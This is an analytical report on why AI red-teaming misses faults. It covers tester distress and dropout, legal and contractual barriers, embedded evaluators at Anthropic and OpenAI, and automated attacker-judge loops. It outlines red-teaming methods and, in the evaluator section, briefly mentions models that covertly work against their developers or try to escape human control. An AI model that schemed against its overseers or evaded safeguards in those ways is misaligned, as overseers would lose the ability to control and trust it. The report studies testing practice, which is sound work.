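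The evidence for **counselling** is mixed. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but they were no less distressed overall. People in trouble are more likely to seek help, so a simple comparison could hide a benefit. About 61% of the moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so employers should probably ensure that counsellors don't report to managers. The African moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed found their employers' wellness programmes inadequate, and many couldn't afford help elsewhere.

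Limits on exposure make sense, but nobody has established where the limit should be. In both of Spence's surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day were worse off than those who saw it less than once a month. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of an extra hour a day among people who mostly did two to four. Together, these results suggest that reducing exposure from daily to occasional might help more than cutting an hour from a shift. Gauthier and colleagues call for trials that change people's hours and measure the effects. Employers of testers would have to decide whether to count only the time spent reading harmful answers or also the time spent thinking up ways to get them.

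The evidence on blurring pictures or turning them grey is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite research in which grey images made moderation less of a burden without impairing people's judgment, while heavy blurring made it harder to recognise what was wrong. But a 2026 study by Lewitzka and colleagues suggests that these changes don't reduce psychological harm. They would also do little for people testing a chatbot, who have to read the words to know whether a test has succeeded. Moderators also find videos easier to watch with the sound off, but people testing a system that speaks have to listen to it.

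Some plausible protections have failed. Trauma specialists have advised journalists to picture a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen, and Pendse and colleagues passed the suggestion on to red-teamers. *No evidence of protection* reports that imagining the glass did not reduce psychological harm in content moderation. In another experiment, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed experienced moderators pleasant pictures, including baby animals, during breaks from a simulated task, and the pictures made them more stressed.

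These failures are a reason for caution about the other techniques that Pendse and colleagues borrow from the theatre. The researchers suggest that testers could treat the malicious user as a separate character, use a different computer account for attacks, and talk about the role afterwards, much as actors do to leave a part behind. Nobody has tested whether this helps red-teamers. The techniques take little effort and seem unlikely to do harm, but the same was true of the baby animals, which did not help.

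The Korean researchers screened volunteers, watched for distress, let people stop at any time on full pay, and offered meditation and counselling. Distress still rose sharply during the task. It might have risen further or lasted longer without these precautions, but the researchers did not test them separately. The precautions would also be expensive to provide for thousands of testers working at home, many of them contractors with no health insurance from the company whose model they are testing.

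## Do reluctance, dropout and habituation leave gaps?

A contractor who finds a subject distressing can decline the task, quit halfway, or carry on until the material stops bothering them. An employer can move the contractor to other work or turn them away. All of this changes who does the testing, but it leaves a gap only if the people who leave or never start would have found something their replacements miss. The developer loses nothing if ten people refuse to test for descriptions of torture and ten equally able people replace them.

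### Warnings and the right to refuse

Two studies of crowdwork looked at how people decide whether to take on disturbing tasks. In hour-long sessions for *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who write tasks for crowdworkers, and three employees of labour platforms to suggest improvements to mock-ups of content warnings and filters. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 task writers, nine of whom had asked crowdworkers to write hostile prompts.

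Many task writers worried that fewer workers would take tasks that carried warnings. One expected most people to switch on a filter for sensitive material, which could leave too few workers to finish a study. Workers disagreed about filters. Some preferred to read a warning and decide each time, because a filter might hide paid work they would have accepted, but one was willing to lose some tasks to protect their mental health.

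A broad filter can remove more testers than necessary. Someone who can't bear to read about sexual violence might be willing to test for racial slurs, but will see neither task if the only setting is "sensitive content". People also disagree about what the label means. One task writer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers, while another thought of the warnings about nudity and violence before films. Filters for particular subjects would exclude fewer testers, but an employee of one platform said these filters depend on accurately labelled tasks, which are hard to produce in large numbers.

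When warnings are poor, people find out what a task involves only after they have started. One worker gave up on a task because it was too "brutal". Another found part of a task very stressful but could not skip it and finished it anyway. A task writer in Qian and colleagues' interviews noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. Testers who respond this way do little testing, even though they are still included in the number of testers.

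Organisers may never hear from those who quit. One platform showed its feedback form only to people who reached the end of a task, so anyone who left because the material was too upsetting never saw it. A task writer avoided a similar problem by adapting a survey tool to ask people for feedback as they left.

Pay affects who feels free to refuse. One task writer told workers they could stop at any time but would lose their payment if they did. Workers who need the money may then stay and do the work badly. Several workers wanted $30 to $50 an hour for disturbing tasks, and one of them was earning $12.50. Some task writers feared that higher pay would tempt people to ignore the warnings. A platform executive suggested letting workers choose between a few harmful questions and a larger number of harmless ones for the same pay. That would give workers a real alternative, but those who chose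 the harmful questions might be the ones who mind such material least, and they might also be slower to see what is wrong with an answer.

Both studies recorded opinions and memories. The researchers did not count which subjects people skipped, or compare the people who skipped them with those who stayed. Anthropic's 2022 counts of attacks by subject don't show whether testers avoided a subject or lacked ideas for it. Good warnings could even bring in more testers, since people may be more willing to start a task if they know what to expect and trust that they can stop.

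### When testers leave or managers move them

The most detailed account of testers changing jobs comes from China. Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people for *Organization Matters*, including testers at technology companies and outsourcing firms, university researchers, and a product manager. They recruited the interviewees through social media and personal referrals. The average age was 26, more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women.

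One of the women, a 27-year-old who worked for an online shopping company, described how women took over her team's testing for AI-generated pornography. Men outnumbered women when she joined. The colleague who had recommended her for the job had already resigned, and he told her that looking at the images had affected his sex life. A manager also said the work could harm men's health. Men who were uncomfortable with it moved to other tasks or left, and women gradually replaced them. Managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit. She said that by the time of the interview, women did all of this testing, and any woman who joined as a red-teamer was assigned to it.

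Her account is good evidence that distress can change who does a job, at least in one company, but it doesn't show that the new team missed anything. Studies of raters have found mostly small and unstable differences between men and women, so the women may have recognised much the same faults as the men, or a few more. The team probably lost more through turnover, because when a tester resigns, the team loses their practised sense of which requests work. Sending every woman to test for pornography could also leave no women to test the company's other products, such as a shopping assistant that gives women worse advice about loans.

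Other interviewees stayed in their jobs but came under pressure to find less. A tester at an outsourcing firm said that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that they should let the "blue team", which defends the system, win because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another outsourced tester's team made a weather-prediction system produce reports of invented disasters, which the managers at first thought might be useful for publicity. When the team then found that it could interrupt the system's sensors and that the defenders could not fix the weakness, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

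The weather team had already done the difficult work of eliciting and recognising a serious fault. The order to stop its attacks prevented it from finding others, and a different mix of testers might have received the same order. Timing helps explain the managers' reaction. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the product, when fixing a deep flaw could delay the release. Junior testers are also badly placed to insist that their findings matter. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another the whole red team was four part-time interns.

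Instructions can also narrow what testers look for. A manager told one outside expert not to bother with attacks that people had already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. If the manager was wrong, the test would miss the attacks that criminals could most easily copy.

Ren and colleagues did not check these stories against company records, and people who agree to an interview about a frustrating job may be unusually frustrated. The managers might also have had reasons the testers didn't know about, such as a risk of disrupting real forecasts. Similar reluctance to speak up may exist elsewhere. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared damaging their reputations.

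### Should welfare checks exclude people with relevant experience?

To test how a chatbot answers someone in an abusive relationship, an organiser would benefit from testers who have been in one. They may notice that a friendly suggestion, such as telling a partner about plans to leave, could get someone hurt. But they are also more likely than other volunteers to find the test distressing, and a welfare check may exclude them for that reason.

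Suppose 200 people volunteer, including 20 who have survived abuse. The check excludes 12 of the survivors and nine of the other 180 volunteers. Each survivor has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous answer that nobody else would recognise. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors of abuse | 20 | 8 |
| Other volunteers | 180 | 171 |
| Chance that somebody finds the dangerous answer | 88% | 57% |

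The check removes only about a tenth of the volunteers, so the organiser might not notice any change. For 20 survivors to pass the check, 50 would need to volunteer. Even that would work only if the survivors who pass know the same things as those who fail, but people with the worst experiences may know about dangers the others never faced.

The Korean researchers who studied a stereotype about regional universities had a similar problem, because they turned away volunteers with signs of trauma. Nobody knows whether those volunteers would have tried anything that the other testers didn't.

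Some task writers avoid screening because of this potential loss. One whom Qian and colleagues interviewed did not screen workers in advance, to include people from marginalised groups. Another did not use a filter for workers who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the research needed people who would react to it. This may have produced better data, but it also showed upsetting material to people who had not agreed to see it. An honest description of the task, addressed to people with the relevant experience, could have attracted sensitive workers who knew what they were accepting.

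In Qian and colleagues' sessions, an employee of a labour platform proposed the opposite approach of restricting tasks about self-harm to "expert" workers, such as people with a background in counter-terrorism. These workers might cope better with violent material, but that doesn't mean they know how a suicidal teenager writes or which reply would make things worse. An organiser who selects for toughness can end up with testers who are safe from harm but know too little about the subject to help.

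Letting people decide for themselves is a reasonable alternative, though they don't always know their limits. One crowdworker was shown a violent fight in a task and only then learned that they never wanted to see people getting injured. Another said that many workers ignore warnings because they just want the money. A signed consent form therefore doesn't fulfill an employer's duty of care, especially if the employer pays badly and offers no support.

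Questionnaires are a crude way to decide for testers whether they should do the work. In the Seattle study of moderators, an employer who relied on the questionnaires would have turned away at least four people who did not have PTSD. A conversation with a clinician costs more but would exclude fewer people unnecessarily.

People who are excluded from writing attacks can still contribute what they know. A survivor of abuse could suggest situations to test and explain which kinds of advice are dangerous, and other people could then write the prompts and read most of the replies. This would miss some faults that only the survivor would recognise, but it is still much better than never asking survivors, and easier to justify than paying them to relive the abuse.

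### Does long exposure change a tester's judgement?

Habituation means reacting less strongly to material after seeing it repeatedly. Some crowdworkers told Qian and colleagues that they had got used to harmful content, and one task writer thought the work could be "a little numbing". Habituation could help testers, who may try a subject more often and for longer once they no longer dread it. For example, a tester who became twice as likely to try a subject but a third less likely to recognise a bad answer would still find a given fault about a third more often, provided their chances of eliciting and reporting it stayed the same.

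Repetition can also make people more likely to believe false claims. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* covers 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025.

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested whether moderators are more likely to believe claims they have seen before. They worked with TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employed several of the researchers. In the first experiment, 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, read 16 headlines about COVID-19 and rated how interesting they were. After filling in some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones. Half of the headlines were false.

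The moderators judged 45.3% of the new headlines to be true, compared with 48.5% of those they had already seen. This is an increase of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms, which is the figure the paper gives. Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines. Moderators could still tell the two apart, and the difference between their average ratings of true and false headlines was more than six times the effect of repetition.

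The second experiment tested a remedy on 239 other moderators. When they first saw the headlines, some rated how interesting they were, as before, and the others rated their accuracy. Repetition made false headlines more believable to the group that had rated interest, but not to the group that had rated accuracy. The estimated benefit of the accuracy question was 0.15 points on a six-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28. Surveys of about 2,200 members of the public in India and the Philippines gave similar results, so the remedy probably works, though exactly how much it helps moderators is uncertain.

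If testers reacted in the same way, they would accept about three more answers in every hundred as true once they had seen the claims before. This might matter to someone who spends a week getting a chatbot to repeat the same medical falsehood. But checking for accuracy protected the moderators, so testers who already check every answer are at less risk than those who think only about whether an attack has got past the safeguards. Asking testers to judge accuracy the first time they see a claim would add almost no extra work.

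The experiment tested the effect of one earlier look at a headline, in the same session, so it can't show what happens over months. Lin and colleagues mention press reports of moderators who came to doubt the Holocaust after reviewing conspiracy theories, but these are individual accounts. The experiment also didn't test whether people become more tolerant of cruelty or prejudice, which is the more obvious worry for red-teaming. A 2023 study by Pillai, Fazio and Effron, which Lin and colleagues cite, provides some evidence that they could. It found that descriptions of wrongdoing seemed "more true but less unethical" when people had encountered them repeatedly.

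Rating drift is a gradual change in a rater's standards. It can be hard to detect because companies often check raters by measuring how well they agree with each other, and people who do the same work may drift together. Suppose three raters each have a 50% chance of flagging a certain kind of insult and the majority decides, so the panel flags it 50% of the time. If one rater's chance falls to 40%, the panel's rate falls to 45%. If all three fall to 40%, the panel's rate falls to about 35%, but the raters agree with each other slightly more often than before.

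An organiser can check for drift by mixing the same few conversations into the work at the start and again some weeks later. If the verdicts change, the raters may have got worse, learned the policy better or become tired. Tired raters should return to their old verdicts after a week off, while a lasting change suggests learning or drift. Comparing the later verdicts with those of new raters trained in the same policy can help to show which.

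### When staff object to the employer

In 2026, several people left AI companies because they objected to what the companies were building. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September and warned that the company was being irresponsible (Higgins, *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*, 2026). According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he told the BBC that the people still there were frightened too.

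Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, went further in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes came second to releasing the next model. He conceded that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire people like them, so he has an interest in where they go.

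If the most worried employees leave, those who remain may look less hard for serious faults. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described colleagues who feared that "less conscientious people" would take their places if they left. But some worried employees stay. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Such people might test very carefully, or they might stop reporting problems that they expect the company to ignore.

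A tester who resigns can also continue testing elsewhere. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. An outside evaluator gains from hiring someone who knows how a developer works, and that person no longer has a boss who needs the model to pass. But if evaluators recruit mainly from the companies they assess, the two groups may share habits and overlook the same faults, which would make the outside evaluation less useful than it appears.

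Outside evaluators can lose people too. On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had taken leave or received counselling because of mental-health problems. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intense testing before model releases and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading, according to a Korean account of the story, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026). A small institute testing to a fixed release date may have nobody to replace a specialist who goes on leave in the final week, so it might shorten the test or drop a subject.

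Nobody has measured how these departures and absences affected the findings. The people who explained themselves publicly were a small and unusual group, and not all of them were testers. An outsider who sees fewer reported faults in the next system card can't tell whether the model improved, the best testers left, or the company changed what it publishes.

### A study that could measure the gaps

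A developer could find out whether reluctance, dropout and habituation leave gaps by planting faults in a test version of a chatbot, as researchers did in railway signalling software. Some faults would concern distressing subjects and others neutral ones, and some would require particular knowledge to recognise. Because the developer would know every planted fault, it could see which ones a group of testers missed and whether they had failed to try the subject, elicit the faulty answer, recognise it or report it.

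The researchers would need to record people's backgrounds and relevant experience before telling them what subjects the tests cover. They could then give different groups honest warnings with different amounts of detail, let everyone refuse or stop on full pay, and record who did. If people with a certain experience refused more often and the remaining testers missed the faults related to it, the refusals would be a likely cause. To check, the researchers could ask those who refused what they would have tried, without showing them any of the AI's replies, and have somebody else run their suggestions. Any planted fault that only these suggestions exposed would be part of the gap left by the refusals. The same method would work for people who quit or failed a welfare check.

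Measuring habituation would take longer. Researchers would randomly assign testers who agreed to the work to spend several weeks on either distressing or neutral subjects. The testers would judge the same set of answers at the start, at the end and after a break. If each person judged only one answer, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often testers flag a bad answer. They could use fewer people if each judged many answers. Clinicians would have to monitor the testers throughout. Some testers would probably drop out, and researchers would have to keep following them.

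Pressure from managers is harder to study, because managers may behave better when they know researchers are watching. Comparing testers' private logs with the reports that reach senior staff would at least show which findings were left out. A large developer could start by checking its existing records to see whether testers report fewer faults in a subject after an experienced tester leaves it. It could also check them to see whether a newcomer who tries the same model version finds faults that the regular team had stopped noticing.

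## What do law, contracts and access rules keep out of testing?

The law can stop a willing and able tester from looking for a fault. Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case. To check directly whether an image generator will produce it, a tester has to request such an image, and if the generator complies, the tester has made an illegal image.

### Why hardly anyone can test for abuse images

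In the UK, creating or possessing child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, is a crime whatever the person's intent, as the law firm CMS explains in *UK proposes new law to combat AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2025). Testers risked committing an offence even if they produced an image by accident, according to *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed.

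US federal law also bans making and possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of a real child. It has no general exception for people who test AI systems. Someone with fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy the images or report them to the police, and let nobody else see them. This defence may protect a person who finds an image by accident, but it covers only possession, and a tester has deliberately asked for the image.

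In the detection formula, these laws bring the chance of trying the subject close to zero for every law-abiding tester, so a larger or more varied pool doesn't help. The laws don't stop criminals from producing this material. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase it gives implies a total of 13 the year before.

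### How the UK moved to authorise testers

On 12 November 2025, the UK government proposed a legal defence for approved testers who check whether AI models can produce child abuse images. A Home Office minister set out the clauses, which also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). Ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities as testers, according to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Later that month, a minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for these images (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

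The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. The factsheet describes the defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to test, so a company or charity still needs a minister to use that power before it can start testing. The power doesn't oblige anyone to test. When the government announced the plan, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted it to do more.

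The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. It includes defences for the intelligence services, for the media regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who acted to prevent or investigate crime. A tester might rely on the last defence, but would have to prove it after being charged, which is poor protection for an employee deciding whether to run a test.

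In August 2026, the government's legislation website still marked the new offence as not yet in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. Making an abuse image with an ordinary AI model was already a crime under a 1978 law, so the delay does not make it legal for a developer to do this without permission.

Developers can use indirect tests instead. They can disconnect the image generator and send written requests to the safety filter to see whether it blocks them. They can check whether a system produces sexual images of adults, since one that produces no sexual images at all is less likely to produce abusive ones. They can also search the training data for known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, so nobody has to look at the pictures. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this approach in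 2023 on LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand abuse images.

A system could pass all of these tests and still fail a direct one. The filter may miss a phrase the testers didn't know, and a model can sometimes produce things that weren't in its training data. A direct test by a few authorised specialists would give better evidence, but they would have to cover every kind of request offenders might make, and nobody outside the group could check their work.

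### When a company bans the tester

Looking for most faults is legal, but a company's terms of service may still forbid it. Terms often prohibit attempts to get around a system's safeguards, which are much of a tester's work, and a company that notices such attempts can close the tester's account.

Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Midjourney banned him when he reported his first results and again after he opened a new account to finish the project.

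Even a small risk of suspension adds up over a long test. Suppose each prompt has a 1% chance of getting the account suspended. A hobbyist who sends ten prompts to get a funny screenshot has about a 10% chance of losing the account. A researcher who needs 200 prompts to show that a chatbot gives women worse career advice has an 87% chance of losing it before finishing. The rules therefore most discourage slow, systematic work, which bounties already reward poorly. They are also a stronger deterrent to people who test under their own names and need the account for their jobs than to people who can open another one under a pseudonym.

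Computer-misuse law adds a more serious but less certain risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers and allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department wrote that policy with security flaws in mind, so it applies less clearly to someone testing a model for racist answers. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

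### Safe harbours and flaw reports

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Under the technical one, it would promise not to close their accounts for doing so.

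Some developers had already promised not to sue people who looked for security holes. Longpre and colleagues wanted similar protection for research into bias, privacy and other harms. They worried that if companies chose which researchers to protect, they could favour those they expected to be friendly. They suggested that universities or another independent body could vet researchers, or that companies could give people who lose their accounts a fair appeal.

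The main difficulty is that criminals can also claim to be doing research. If a company switched off its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be a tester, anyone could get around them. The proposal partly avoids this by judging conduct, such as whether the person reported the fault and avoided harming others. But a company often has to decide whether to close an account before it knows what the person will do with the results.

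*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting faults, programmes at each developer that accept a wide range of faults and protect those who report them, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. If a tester tells only one company, its competitors' users may remain exposed, but posting the method online would also inform attackers.

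Companies and governments have adopted parts of these ideas. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to relax terms of service that would forbid it. In 2024, however, US copyright officials declined to exempt this kind of research from the law against breaking digital locks, because they thought the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' terms and account bans.

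All of these protections have limits. HackerOne's covers only companies that choose it, and only systems they own or control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties accept some faults and exclude others, so a person who finds a model producing a slur may know where to report it but not whether the company will excuse how they found it.

### What happened between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's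 bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Both claims can be true, because research standards and a company's bounty rules can differ. The weakness was real, and criminals could have used it. But the customers whose details Cathedral's agents reached had not agreed to take part in a test, and Anthropic could not have authorised an intrusion into another company's software.

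Cathedral was testing a company's computer systems, so its case has little bearing on people who type prompts into a chatbot, though it shows a weakness of safe harbours. They protect good-faith testers who follow the rules, but the tester and the company may later disagree about whether the tester followed them. If the company decides, a cautious person will stop well short of the limit. A startup with lawyers and something to gain from publicity can risk going closer than a student can.

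### What do secrecy agreements hide?

A developer may reasonably want secrecy before it gives somebody an unreleased model or pays them to find a way past its biological safeguards, but some people won't accept the work on those terms. An academic who needs publications has less reason to sign an agreement that may keep the results private, and a journalist or campaigner may be unable to sign it. The artists who protested about Sora objected to needing OpenAI's approval before they shared their videos. No study has measured how many testers turn down work because of secrecy requirements.

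Secrecy rules can also keep testers who accept them from consulting people who could help. The outside evaluator METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. If one of them gets a puzzling answer in Thai, they can't simply show it to a Thai-speaking colleague on another project. The rule reduces leaks, but it may also make it less likely that anyone recognises a fault.

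Secrecy also affects which results reach the public. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved what METR disclosed about them and could withdraw without any announcement. Readers therefore can't know whether the companies that remained are typical or just the ones that liked their results. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process.

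A company's summary may be accurate and still leave out something important. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. The public version matched the central estimate but omitted this uncertainty, which readers learned about only because METR had seen both versions.

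### METR's redacted report

METR later studied the same question from inside Anthropic. The study is the fullest example so far of what happens when an evaluator with deep access tries to publish, though it was not red-teaming. METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, conducting about fifteen interviews and examining internal data (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

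METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

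Anthropic said that the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. After a committee of British MPs asked about them, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December to give the committee the full report, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the race that worries METR, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment.

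METR was at least allowed to say how much evidence was missing. If it hadn't been, readers might have assumed that they were seeing all the evidence, and thought the conclusion poorly supported or METR's access shallow.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have worked by invitation for years. OpenAI has given selected organisations early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026, some evaluators began working in AI companies' offices.

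In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that METR staff had "employee-like access". It wanted evaluators with relevant expertise who held no equity in the company and did not depend on it financially. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for three of these arrangements show how far "embedded" can vary:

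| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into preset categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
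| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using conversations with staff | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |

The details of METR's terms at Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR says Anthropic had a broader right for its November report and could redact any non-public information. Preset categories offer little protection if they are wide or if the company alone interprets them.

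OpenAI has more say over who comes in and what they see. It must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It also says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought that OpenAI had retreated from the promise.

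Apollo's limit on conversations keeps gossip out of the report, but it could matter a great deal because staff often know about problems that nobody has written down. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions.

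A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings on internal-only models. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, which has authority but is part of the organisation being assessed.

### Does deeper access make up for the company's choice of evaluator?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. An outsider with an ordinary account can't examine the internal use or the procedures. This is a strong argument for access, and it makes the ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models harder to defend.

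Critics object to the evaluator's dependence on the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but banks don't choose their examiners and can't ask them to leave.

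Gyges' objection is mostly about power, and it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR published the extent of Anthropic's redactions, which a captive evaluator might have left out. An evaluator's reputation also depends on looking independent. The pressure is more likely to affect small choices, such as which questions to pursue in eleven weeks or how strongly to word a doubtful result, and readers can't easily detect it there.

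Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that an evaluator can't simply certify that a company has passed, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks the evidence should be public so that other people can argue about it and standards can develop. Replacing the company's private judgment with METR's would help only to the extent that readers trust METR more than the company.

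When a company chooses its testers, it also influences which subjects get attention. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, and Transluce for weaknesses in OpenAI's own tests of deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. These are important risks that outsiders can't examine well, but the four organisations have similar expertise and worries. None has announced plans to test for regional slurs or bad medical advice in Swahili. People who know those subjects will mostly have to test from outside, with an ordinary account that the company can close.

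## Can AI testers, better recruitment and fuller reports close the gaps?

A developer that can't find willing testers can automate much of their work. In automated red-teaming, AI models write the attacks, judge the results, or do both. They don't need counselling, won't resign in protest and can write in dozens of languages, so they might seem to solve most of the problems with human testers.

### How automated red-teaming works

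Most automated red-teaming systems link three models in a loop. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judging model decides whether the answer is harmful. The attacker then uses the verdict to write its next prompt. In some systems it just revises the failed attempt. In others, developers train the attacker on the verdicts so that it writes more prompts like those that worked.

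Tava trained an attacker in this way for *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals from a public list. A smaller chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether each attack had succeeded. Tava also trained the chatbot to refuse attacks that had worked, so the attacker had to keep adapting. After 24 updates, each of the three runs had produced 36,864 attacks, almost as many as Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers wrote in 2022.

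Automation saves a lot of time. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test of Meta's Llama Scout in which an automated system ran 7,727 trials on 68 harmful goals in about three hours. Nobody had to invent abuse or play an abuser. But the system classified 232 findings as critical, and checking them at ten minutes each would take a person almost 39 hours. Reading all the trials at one a minute would take about 129 hours. Much of the human work therefore moves from writing attacks to checking results, which a developer in a hurry can skip.

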